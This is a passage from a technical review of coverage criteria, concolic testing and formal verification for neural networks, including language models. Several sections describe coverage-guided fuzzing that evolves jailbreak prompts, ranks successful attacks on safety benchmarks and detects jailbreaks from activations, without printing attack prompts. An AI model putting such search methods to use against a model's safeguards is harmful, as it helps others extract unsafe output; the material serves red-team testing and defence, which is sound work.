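The case for neuron coverage relied heavily on the success of code coverage, but software researchers disagree about how well code coverage predicts whether tests will find bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults each suite detected. Once they accounted for the number of tests in a suite, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. Larger suites tend to cover more code and find more faults, so a study that ignores size, as the DeepGauge comparison on MNIST does, can make coverage look more useful than it is.

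In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. They found a very strong correlation between how much code a fuzzer covered and how many bugs it found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with ranking them by bugs found, so the fuzzer that covered the most code was not necessarily the best at finding bugs.

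These findings are compatible. A fuzzer that keeps reaching new code will usually keep finding bugs, but coverage may still be too crude a measure for choosing between two good fuzzers or two test suites of equal size. Code coverage also shows the tester which code no test has run, which is useful whether or not coverage correlates with finding bugs. A gap in neuron coverage is less informative, because a neuron below the threshold may still have contributed to every prediction.

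## Coverage criteria for language models

### Which criteria testers can still compute

Some coverage criteria for image classifiers take too much computation on a language model. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded hidden states (the activation vectors inside a model) for 8,000 prompts. The states took up 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per prompt. By their estimate, the prompts amounted to 0.0002% of the training data. At the same rate, the states for all the training data would fill about 2.6 million terabytes.

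Surprise coverage needs those states because it measures how far each test is from the training examples. K-multisection and boundary coverage need only each neuron's lowest and highest activation, so a tester can store just those two values and update them as the model runs. But the model would still have to process all its training data again. Zhou and colleagues ruled out all three criteria, along with causal coverage, which takes hundreds of times as long as neuron coverage. They kept neuron coverage, top-k coverage, top-k patterns, TensorFuzz's distance rule and a version of NLC that uses no training data.

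Ren and colleagues got a different list because they took shortcuts. They estimated each neuron's range from the training data for a single task, such as sorting news stories by subject, and applied causal coverage to only three layers. They left out sign-sign coverage, which compares every pair of tests. By their analysis, its running time grows with the square of the number of tests times the square of the number of neurons, so 10,000 tests of a model with a million neurons would take about 10²⁰ steps.

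A language model also produces a new set of activations for every token, so testers have to decide which tokens to count. Zhou and colleagues mainly used the last token of the prompt, whose activations can carry information from all the earlier tokens. Ren and colleagues averaged over all the input tokens, which gives a stable summary but can dilute a signal that appears at only one or two tokens.

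### Telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts, then added either 500 paraphrases of prompts already in the set or 500 jailbreak prompts. A good coverage score should barely change when the paraphrases are added but rise when the jailbreak prompts are. The table gives the average change in score for the attention layers.

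| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | +3.2% | +15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | +7.5% | +17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | +33.0% | +33.0% |
| TensorFuzz distance | +24.1% | +45.9% |
| NLC | +2.8% | +44.0% |

The 500 added prompts were a third of the original 1,500, so a 33% rise in top-k patterns means that almost every added prompt counted as new, whatever it contained. NLC separated the two kinds of prompt well on average, but the jailbreaks raised it by 5% on one model and 109% on another. Zhou and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage and top-k coverage were the most dependable criteria.

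They also replaced 500 of the ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, keeping the set the same size. Neuron coverage in the attention layers still rose, by 5% to 18% depending on the model, so the effect doesn't come only from having more prompts. In the feed-forward layers, coverage changed by less than 2% in either direction.

It's less clear that the rise has anything to do with failures. Coverage also rose on OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, which had no safety training and therefore no trained refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Pythia had the largest rise of the four models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks activate neurons associated with harmful subjects, but they also note that these prompts often use unusual templates and instructions. A harmless prompt written in the same style might raise coverage just as much.

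Jailbreaks raised neuron coverage more than paraphrases did, by 6 to 19 percentage points in the attention layers and 1 to 4 in the feed-forward layers. The difference was largest in a run of consecutive blocks, often near the middle of the model, such as blocks 5 to 21 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. It shrank in the three larger models when they went on to generate ten tokens of their replies, so activations from prefill are more informative than those from the reply for distinguishing jailbreaks from paraphrases.

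Zhou and colleagues used these findings to build a jailbreak detector. They counted the active neurons in each block's attention layer, which gives 12 numbers for a model with 12 blocks. They then trained a small classifier on the counts for 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreaks. The detector's accuracy averaged 93.61% over three models and six test sets, while the best competing detector averaged between 48% and 77%, depending on the model. Accuracy was lower on some kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The detector detected 77% to 89% of attacks that append a machine-optimised string to a request, and it misclassified 5% to 18% of the harmless questions in a truthfulness benchmark as jailbreaks.

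They also tried prioritising tests by marking a prompt as worth running if its coverage gain exceeded the average gain from a single paraphrase, and as redundant otherwise. On an even mix of paraphrases and jailbreaks, this sorted 84% to 91% of the prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Both results depend on labels that record where a prompt came from, but a red team needs to predict what the model will do. Suppose the team has 1,000 jailbreak attempts, of which 30 will work. A detector that labels all 1,000 as jailbreaks is perfectly accurate but doesn't help the team choose which to run first. The detector could also delay the discovery of a new kind of failure, because it would put a prompt that looks ordinary but produces a bad reply at the bottom of the list.

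A small experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to the red team's problem. GPT-4 rewrote five jailbreak prompts over five rounds, and the rewrites that increased coverage most in each round became the seeds for the next. A comparison run chose seeds at random. Each method produced 250 prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the fifth round, there were 32 successes with coverage guidance and 12 without.

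This is encouraging, but the counts for the first round were already 6 and 2. Zhou and colleagues say that GPT-4 writes the first rewrites before any selection by coverage, so chance probably explains that early lead. With one model and five starting prompts, chance could also explain much of the final gap.

### Errors, noise and diversity

Ren and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs, which Ma and colleagues' comparison on images could not do. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to the spelling or wording. They put an altered text in a "noisy" set if the model's answer stayed the same and in an "erroneous" set if it changed. The texts in both sets are new to the model, but only those in the erroneous set expose errors. For example, a sentiment classifier might still label a restaurant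 review as positive when "wonderful" becomes "wonderfull" but label it as negative when the word becomes "wondrful".

They tested neuron, k-multisection, boundary, strong activation and causal coverage, along with two versions of NLC. They list six models, although they give the number as five in their introduction. Their detailed tables cover only BERT, T5 and a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters.

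Coverage rose by almost the same amount for both sets. Averaged over the 33 combinations of criterion setting and model type in Ren and colleagues' table, noisy texts raised it by about 4.6 percentage points and erroneous texts by about 4.8. Ren and colleagues give the gap as 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results section, but the averages from the table differ by about 0.23 points. The gap was statistically significant for many settings, so it is probably real, but far too small to help a tester find errors.

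Boundary coverage can rise just because a test set gets bigger. Suppose a tester estimates a neuron's normal range from 5,000 texts and then runs 5,000 similar test texts. The highest activation is equally likely to come from either group, and so is the lowest, so boundary coverage will be about 50% by chance. With 10,000 test texts, it will be about 67%. In Ren and colleagues' classification experiments, coverage was 45% to 50% on the original texts and 62% to 70% after they added the erroneous ones. If they estimated the ranges from a sample about the same size as the test set, chance alone would produce scores like these.

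The criteria did better as measures of diversity. Ren and colleagues followed Yuan and colleagues' ranking test, but replaced the shuffled reviews with slightly altered copies of a small subset of the originals. The expected order (originals, larger altered set, smaller altered set) held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. They also compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category and 5,000 from two categories, and coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases.

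Size again explains part of each expected order, because two of the three sets differ mainly in how many texts they contain. The other comparisons suggest that coverage reflects variety, so it could help a team with a limited budget choose a broad sample of texts to label. But Ren and colleagues did not compare coverage with measures of variety that use only the text, which require much less computation.

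Their last experiment used coverage to guide a fuzzer. Each method generated 10,000 texts from 1,000 seeds by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words.

| Guidance | Texts that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 16.04% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 18.01% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 18.15% |
| All three combined | 20.45% |

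The combined method found 29% more errors than random mutation, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The abstract gives the same 4.56 figure, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which matches nothing in the table. Neuron coverage alone gained 0.15 points, which is well within the range of chance.

Even the larger gain may not come entirely from coverage. The guided fuzzer puts mutated texts back in its queue and mutates them again, so some texts accumulate several edits. The random baseline mutates the original seeds. A text with more edits is more likely to change the model's answer, sometimes because the edits have changed the text's meaning. A better baseline would also put texts back in the queue, but choose them at random.

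### Counting activations over time

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) included a baseline of that kind. LeCov is a set of nine coverage criteria for language models, most of which account for changes in a model's activations as it generates its reply.

Three of the criteria count neurons. Write a(n, x, t) for the activation of neuron n at step t of the reply to prompt x, and |N| for the number of neurons. Then

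instant coverage = (neurons with a(n, x, t) > h for at least one prompt and step) / |N|

frequent coverage = (neurons with a(n, x, t) > h at more than r steps of at least one reply) / |N|

where h and r are limits that the tester sets. Suppose a model writes a four-token reply, h is 0.5 and r is 2. One neuron has activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, another has 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and a third stays below 0.5. Instant coverage is 2/3, because two neurons exceed the threshold at some point. Frequent coverage is 1/3, because only the second neuron does so more than twice. The remaining neuron criterion is top-k coverage, counted over every step of the reply.

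Four other criteria summarise the output of each attention head by its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how many of them are extreme). Each criterion counts the bins that its statistic falls into, as k-multisection coverage does for activations. The last two criteria do the same for the model's uncertainty about its next token and for the likelihood of its output.

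Xie and colleagues looked for false answers and toxic text. In their guided tests, a fuzzer deleted, inserted, swapped or replaced words in prompts and saved any prompt that raised coverage. They compared the coverage criteria with random saving and two versions of AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. On LLaMA2-7B, the share of tests that triggered a failure averaged 76% for the coverage criteria and 57% for the other methods. On Vicuna, another open model, the averages were 49% and 43%.

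Those averages mix strong and weak competitors. For LLaMA2-7B on one set of factual questions, random saving reached 60%, the better version of AutoDAN reached 70% and instant coverage reached 86%. This is some of the better evidence for coverage guidance on language models, because random saving also lets edits accumulate. However, instant coverage was the best criterion in only six of eight combinations of model and dataset, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which criterion to choose. It's also not obvious why instant coverage did so well, because in a separate experiment on LLaMA2-7B, 1,000 tests already had instant coverage of 91% to 99.6%, which leaves few new neurons to reach.

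Some of the failures could also be reasonable replies that a judge marked as false, because a fuzzer's edits can change a question's meaning. Deleting "not" from "Which of these animals is not a mammal?" changes the answer, and deleting "mammal" may leave the question with no answer at all.

LeCov's results on prioritisation were mixed. Xie and colleagues ranked existing prompts by coverage and scored each ranking by its error, so lower scores are better. For Vicuna on trivia questions, frequent coverage averaged 0.44 and random selection about 0.51. For toxic text from the same model, random selection scored about 0.84 and beat eight of the nine criteria. The three neuron criteria all scored about 0.95.

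### Coverage of safety concepts

The criteria so far count every neuron or attention head, whether or not it has anything to do with the failures that the tester cares about. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, count only activity along directions that they extract from harmful prompts. Their method starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over categories of harm. They run the model on these, take the activation vectors from four middle layers and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They keep the top 64 directions in each layer and treat each one as a safety concept. If v is one of these directions, h(x) is the vector for prompt x and μ is the average vector for the calibration set, then

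concept activation f(x) = v · (h(x) − μ)

The method needs only one pass over each prompt, and it reduces thousands of activations per layer to 64 numbers. Wei and colleagues then calculate six coverage scores from these numbers.

A toy example with three concepts shows how the scores differ. Prompt A has concept activations of (7, 6, 0) and prompt B has (1, 6, 8). With a threshold of 5, A activates concepts 1 and 2, and B activates concepts 2 and 3. The calibration prompts form two clusters, centred at (7, 6, 1) and (1, 1, 9).

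| Criterion | What it counts | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Concepts that at least one prompt activates | 3/3 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Concepts among the k strongest for at least one prompt (k = 1) | 2/3 |
| Feature intensity coverage | Bins of activation strength reached (two per concept, below and above 5) | 5/6 |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of concepts that one prompt activates together | 2/3 |
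| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters that are the nearest one to at least one prompt | 2/2 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with at least one prompt that is nearest to them but more than 4 units away | 1/2 |

The two prompts cover every concept, but neither activates concepts 1 and 3 together, so a tester who looks at pairs would know to try that combination next. A close paraphrase of prompt A would not raise any of the scores.

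Wei and colleagues tested the method on three models of about 7 billion parameters, using two benchmarks of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They added different kinds of prompt to a base set and measured the average change in the six RACC scores and in five neuron criteria.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
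| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Benign prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

On average, the neuron criteria rose most when Wei and colleagues added benign prompts, which are useless for this kind of test, while RACC barely changed. The neuron criteria varied widely, though. Plain neuron coverage was already close to 100% and rose by less than 1%, while top-k patterns on ORBench rose by 84% from an average of about five patterns. Percentages calculated from such a small base may make the neuron criteria look more erratic, but they don't change the order of the results.

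RACC is less convincing as a way to recognise successful jailbreaks. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised it by less than two points more than other harmful prompts did. Wei and colleagues also varied the settings of each score for Vicuna. In their tables, ordinary harmful prompts raised coverage more than jailbreaks did in 29 of the 36 fixed settings, and jailbreaks raised it more in only four. These results don't support their claim that jailbreaks consistently produced the larger gain.

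Coverage scores may reflect a prompt's topic more than whether it is harmful or likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues found that the ORBench prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was a question about protecting user data from hackers. It activated 24 concepts at once, covering 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs, but it is not wrong for a model to answer it.

### How the rankings compare with chance

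Wei and colleagues also used RACC to decide which prompts to run first. In one task, half of the candidate prompts were useful and the rest were paraphrases or benign. They ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage each would add to a fixed base set, then measured how early the useful prompts appeared. They scored the order from 0 to 1 using the area under a curve, where a random order would score about 0.5.

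On SorryBench, RACC scored 0.646 and the neuron criteria scored 0.340. On ORBench, the scores were 0.613 and 0.403. RACC has a large advantage over neuron coverage, as Wei and colleagues report, but on SorryBench its advantage over a random order is less than half as large. The neuron criteria did much worse than a random order because they favoured benign prompts. Reversing their ranking, so that the prompts adding the least neuron coverage run first, would give a score of about 0.66 on SorryBench and 0.60 on ORBench, roughly the same as RACC. A filter that reads only the text might screen out the benign prompts just as well.

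The other task is closer to red teaming. The candidates were all attacks on SorryBench prompts, and 70% of them had failed. Wei and colleagues measured how early the successful attacks appeared in each ranking. RACC scored 0.663 and the neuron criteria 0.561, both better than chance. After half of the batches, RACC had found about 110 successful attacks and the neuron criteria about 89. This is the strongest result for RACC because the labels record what the model did and a red team could save time by following the ranking.

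Half of the RACC ranking also covered 37 categories of harm, compared with 33 for the neuron criteria. This difference is hard to interpret without a random order for comparison. SorryBench has 44 categories, and each batch contained prompts from only one. A random half of the batches would cover about 33 categories if each category had two batches, and about 38 if each had three.

### Sparse autoencoder features as units

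Testers can also measure coverage by counting the SAE features that a test set activates. An SAE has far more features than RACC has directions, and researchers can often describe a feature in words by looking at the texts that activate it. If a test set never activates a feature for medical dosages, for example, the tester knows what kind of prompt to write.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define feature activation coverage as a comparison between two datasets. They pass every token of a text through the SAE and keep each feature's highest value. A feature counts as active if that value exceeds a threshold. A language model first selects the features that are relevant to the task, and then

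FAC = (relevant features active in the new dataset) / (relevant features active in a large reference dataset)

If the reference data activate four relevant features and the new data activate two of them, the score is 2/4 and two features are missing. For each missing feature, Li and colleagues prompt a language model to write texts that match the feature's description. They pick one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then prompt the model for more texts, using both as examples. They keep only the new texts that pass the threshold. The method searches for inputs that reach an unvisited internal state, using the language model to make mutations and the SAE to provide feedback.

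Li and colleagues use the method to produce training data, not to look for failures. They report a correlation of 0.95 between feature coverage and performance after training. Their models, trained on 2,000 synthetic examples, followed instructions about as well as models trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method. They also found that features missing for one family of models could guide the production of useful data for another. These results suggest that feature coverage identifies meaningful gaps in a dataset. However, a gap in training data is different from a failure, since a model may behave well on a prompt that activates a feature for the first time.

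The reference dataset also avoids a problem with counting every feature in the dictionary. Some SAE features are dead, which means no input activates them. If 1,000 of 10,000 features are dead, no test set can cover more than 90%, and a tester might waste time trying to activate the rest. A rare feature also looks dead until some text activates it. The share of active features also depends on the threshold and on prompt length, because a longer prompt gives each feature more chances to exceed the threshold.

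SAE features can also be unstable, unlike a program's branches, which stay the same each time someone measures coverage. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn partly different dictionaries, so a gap that appears with one may have no counterpart in the other. A tester could train several SAEs and look for gaps that appear in all of them, but this multiplies the compute needed.

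### Harms outside the calibration set

RACC can only count concepts that vary within its calibration set, and feature activation coverage can only count features that appear in its reference data. Red teams often want to find kinds of failure that nobody has thought to include in either dataset.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues bears on this, although they designed it to show that RACC measures its intended concepts. They calibrated RACC on two of ORBench's ten categories of harm, then scored sets of 100 prompts. Coverage was 10% lower for sets that shared only one category with the calibration set than for sets from the same two categories, and 25% lower for sets that shared none.

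Wei and colleagues consider this decrease a strength of RACC. It is a drawback for a search, because unfamiliar harms score lower than familiar ones, so a fuzzer that maximises the score will tend to return to harms the tester already knew. Still, about three quarters of the coverage remained even with no shared categories. Harmful prompts from different categories probably share some features, so a new category of harmful request would still add some coverage. However, all ten categories are familiar kinds of harmful request, and a more unusual failure might have much less in common with them.

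In the toy case, the worst outcome occurs when a new kind of harm lies along a fourth direction, at right angles to the three concepts. A prompt with a strength of 9 in that direction has concept activations of (0, 0, 0), so it activates no concept and adds no pair. Cluster boundary coverage rewards prompts that are far from known clusters, but it measures distance using only the three concept activations, so increasing the strength from 9 to 90 would make no difference.

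A tester could also measure what the concepts leave out:

remainder = ‖h(x) − μ‖² − (f₁(x)² + f₂(x)² + f₃(x)²)

The new harm would stand out with a remainder of 81, but a request for a plum jam recipe might too, because benign prompts also differ from the calibration set in ways that the concepts don't describe. Counting everything new brings back the problem that RACC was meant to solve, in which benign prompts raise coverage more than harmful ones do. A tester would need to run the prompts with large remainders and judge the replies to find out which kind of novelty mattered.

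Adding a new harm to the calibration set is fairly easy once someone has found it. For Vicuna on SorryBench, Wei and colleagues got most of the expected results with 20 calibration prompts, although 10 were too few. The first examples of the new harm would still have to come from a search that the old calibration set does not guide.

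## Solving for a failing input: symbolic and concolic execution

Coverage criteria show which internal states the tests have missed, but not how to reach them. A constraint solver can calculate an input that reaches them. SAGE and KLEE used this method to test programs, and it applies almost unchanged to small ReLU networks.

### How a ReLU network breaks into linear pieces

Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

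h₁ = ReLU(x − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(2 − x)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the network fails when y is positive, and a concolic tester starts from the seed x = 0.

1. At x = 0 the first neuron is off, because x − 1 is negative, and the second is on. The path condition is x ≤ 1 and x < 2.
2. On this path h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2 − x, so y = x − 2. That is positive only when x is above 2, which contradicts x ≤ 1. No input on this path fails.
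3. The tester keeps x ≤ 1 and negates x < 2. No number is both at most 1 and at least 2, so the solver rejects this path as impossible.
4. The tester negates x ≤ 1 instead. With the second neuron still on, x lies between 1 and 2, and y = (x − 1) − (2 − x) = 2x − 3. A failure needs x above 1.5, and the solver might return 1.6.
5. The tester runs the network on 1.6. The neurons output 0.6 and 0.4, so y is 0.2 and the network fails.

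The same steps work with more inputs and layers. Once the tester fixes which neurons are active, a layer computes h = D(Wx + b), where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. A stack of such layers is equivalent to a single linear function, y = Ax + c. Each neuron's state adds one linear inequality to the path condition, and linear programming can solve thousands of these together.

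Checking every pattern is impractical because n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test case called ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, so the limit is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Most of these are geometrically impossible, because 50 neurons can cut a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, and six such layers give at most about 10³⁸. Checking that many at a billion per second would still take more than 10²¹ years.

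A cleverer search can skip many patterns, but probably not in every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking properties of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. One VNN-COMP benchmark shows why by turning 3-SAT formulas, a classic family of hard logic puzzles, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network has a failing input exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so a tool that could quickly check every such network could also quickly solve every puzzle.

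### Reluplex, Marabou, DeepConcolic and PyCT

Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper also introduced Reluplex, a solver that avoids checking most of the patterns by delaying the choice between active and inactive. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that can temporarily violate the ReLU rule. In the toy network, it could start from x = 0, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. These values make y positive but break the rule, since the true outputs at x = 0 are 0 and 2. Reluplex then repairs one violation at a time, and splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases only if repairs to it keep failing.

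In 2019, Katz and colleagues released Marabou, which extended the approach to other piecewise-linear functions, such as max pooling (keeping the largest of several values). Marabou can also divide a problem among several processors.

Progress since then has been fast. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks under a limit of 116 seconds per check. Better hardware accounts for part of the gain, but the algorithms have changed too.

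DeepConcolic, a 2019 tool by Sun, Huang and colleagues, uses the solver to raise coverage. It picks a neuron that no test has activated and a stored input that comes close to activating it. It then holds the rest of the relevant activation pattern fixed and uses linear programming to find the nearest input that activates the neuron. In the toy network, the nearest input to 0 that activates the first neuron is just above 1, say 1.01. At that input, y is −0.98, so the new test covers the neuron but is nowhere near a failure. Neuron coverage still has this weakness even when a solver reaches the neurons more exactly.

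PyCT is a concolic tester for ordinary Python programs, and researchers have also used it on networks rewritten in plain Python. It replaces each argument with a proxy object that holds a concrete value and a symbolic expression (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026, *Concolixir*). For the seed x = 0, the proxy first holds 0 and the symbol x, then −1 and x − 1 after the program subtracts 1. When the program tests whether the result is positive, PyCT records x − 1 ≤ 0, which it can later negate and pass to an SMT solver.

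PyCT can only negate conditions it can express. If a program passes a proxy to an outside library that returns an ordinary number, Python discards the symbolic expression, and the solver can't reason about later branches that depend on that number. Regular expressions, JSON parsing and hash functions cause similar problems. Chen and colleagues had a language model suggest seeds at the start and more inputs whenever the solver failed or coverage stalled. PyCT ran each suggestion and collected new constraints from it. Average line coverage rose by 8.6 to 17 percentage points on three groups of Python functions, and API charges for the whole evaluation were $1.63.

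### What a verifier proves and what a tester finds

A concolic tester can stop at the first failing input, whereas a verifier has to prove that a whole region of inputs contains none. A sound verifier never certifies a region that contains a failure. If it is also complete, it can decide whether any region contains a failure, given enough time. Verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown".

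Most of them calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose the toy network failed when h₁ + h₂ was above 1.5. For x between 1 and 2, the sum is (x − 1) + (2 − x), which is always 1, so the region is safe. Simple interval arithmetic can't prove this because it bounds each neuron separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so the upper bound on the sum is 2.

Splitting the region in half solves the problem. For x between 1 and 1.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same bound, so the whole region is safe. Splitting cases and recalculating the bounds until the verifier gets an answer is called branch and bound. A verifier can split a range of inputs, as here, or split a ReLU into its two states.

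A zonotope gives the right answer without a split because it tracks how the neurons vary together. If x = 1.5 + 0.5e, where e ranges from −1 to 1, then h₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e and h₂ = 0.5 − 0.5e. Adding them cancels e and leaves exactly 1.

This is exact only while every ReLU is stable, meaning it stays active or stays inactive across the whole region. For other ReLUs, the verifier uses a larger shape that contains all the true outputs and some false ones, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows. If a ReLU's input z runs from −1 to 1, a common choice allows any output between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the shape allows up to 0.5. Later layers can amplify this gap.

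A red team can't do much with a loose bound. In the interval example, the verifier's upper bound on the sum is 2, but no input produces that value, so there is no failure to reproduce or fix.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is the best evidence of current limits, because the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds quickly on a graphics processor and combines this with branch and bound, won overall in 2026. A tool earned 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

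| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (small sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network in the table had a perfect score and one of the smaller ones had the worst. The input region also matters. In another benchmark, the networks, which included image generators, had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that could vary, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases. A small region probably leaves most ReLUs stable, so few need to be split.

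Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be slow to check. In a separate test, the designers of one benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% of those for the hardest network.

The vision transformers had only two or three layers, and each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. The designers had also removed the images that were easiest to prove or to attack, so 123 of 200 makes the networks look harder to verify than they would on ordinary images. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, but removing most of the images with known counterexamples also removed most of the chances to catch a false proof. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues quote the designers' warning that this benchmark may not reveal unsound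 verifiers.

For a red team, the counterexamples matter more than the proofs. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple ran a standard gradient attack and then calculated bounds without any branching. It produced 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as the best verifier, α,β-CROWN, which produced 1,982. But it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. More than half of each tool's counterexamples came from safeNLP, where both found all 662. On the remaining benchmarks, SuperSimple's gradient attack found 345, about two-thirds as many as the 520 α,β-CROWN found.

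The gap was much wider on a benchmark with planted counterexamples that gradient attacks tend to miss, where α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none. Part of that difference could come from stronger attacks inside α,β-CROWN rather than from its branching. Still, the result suggests that exact methods are most useful for failures that gradient attacks tend to miss.

Verifiers have also become easier to build. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it finished second in the main track with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344.

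### What attention and softmax do to the solver

In a transformer, fixing which ReLUs are active no longer makes the network linear. To decide how much position t should draw on position u, an attention head multiplies a query vector q by a key vector k:

S[t, u] = q(t) · k(u) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. In the first layer, q and k both depend linearly on the input, so their product is quadratic. Softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1:

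P[t, u] = exp(S[t, u]) / (exp(S[t, 1]) + exp(S[t, 2]) + …)

The head multiplies these weights by a third vector that also depends on the input. A solver that handles linear inequalities well must also handle products, exponentials and division. The next layer then repeats these operations on the result.

Verifiers replace each operation with bounds, which quickly become loose. Suppose three attention weights have ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.1 to 0.3. The weights add up to 1, and the first and third total at least 0.6, so the second is at most 0.4 and the first is always the largest. A verifier that ignores the sum can't prove this, because the ranges alone allow the first two weights to both be 0.5.

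In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this fact, along with a kind of zonotope that can represent the products in attention exactly, to analyse GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They took 50 prompts of eight tokens, let every number in the token vectors vary by a small amount, and tried to prove that the model's most likely next token would stay the same. The method certified 98% of the prompts at the smallest amount, 92% at twice that amount and 40% at four times the smallest. A gradient attack combined with random sampling failed to change the token for 100%, 96% and 90% of the prompts at the same three amounts, so most of the drop at the largest amount comes from loose bounds.

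The two larger settings were 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest vector of another token, so the certified region contains no other prompt that a user could type. The certificate is also not a full proof, because one of its error bounds is estimated from 20 random samples and then multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, a gradient attack overturned two certificates, so Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2.

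Their method may be more useful for checking internal signals. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to an earlier copy of the same word. For one head, the strongest attention target provably stayed the same under the smallest perturbation on all 60 prompts with a repeated name. For the other, the proof worked on only one prompt. A tester guiding a search by one of these heads would have good reason to prefer the first.

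### Influence-guided concolic testing of transformers

In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) use PyCT to look for individual failures rather than attempt a proof. They rewrote attention in plain Python, with loops and ordinary numbers, so that PyCT could trace it.

The solver encoding doesn't support exponentials, so PyCT replaces the input to each one with its concrete value from the current run. As a result, the solver treats the attention weights as constants, even though a new input would change them. PyCT runs the original model on every candidate input, so this approximation can make it miss failures but not report false ones.

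The branches come mostly from a detail of the softmax code. To prevent overflow, the code subtracts the largest score in each row before it takes exponentials, and it finds that score with a series of comparisons. PyCT can negate these. In Hong and colleagues' toy transformer, the input is the pair (v, 1) with v = 2, and leaving out a common factor, the scores are:

| | First position | Second position |
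|---|---|---|
| First row | 3v² + 6v + 3 | 6v + 6 |
| Second row | 6v + 6 | 12 |

At v = 2 the first score is the largest in both rows (27 against 18, and 18 against 12). PyCT keeps the first row's outcome, which requires v² ≥ 1, and negates the second row's, which adds the constraint v < 1. Together these require v ≤ −1. The solver returns v = −3, and when PyCT runs the model on this input, the model's answer changes from class 9 to class 8.

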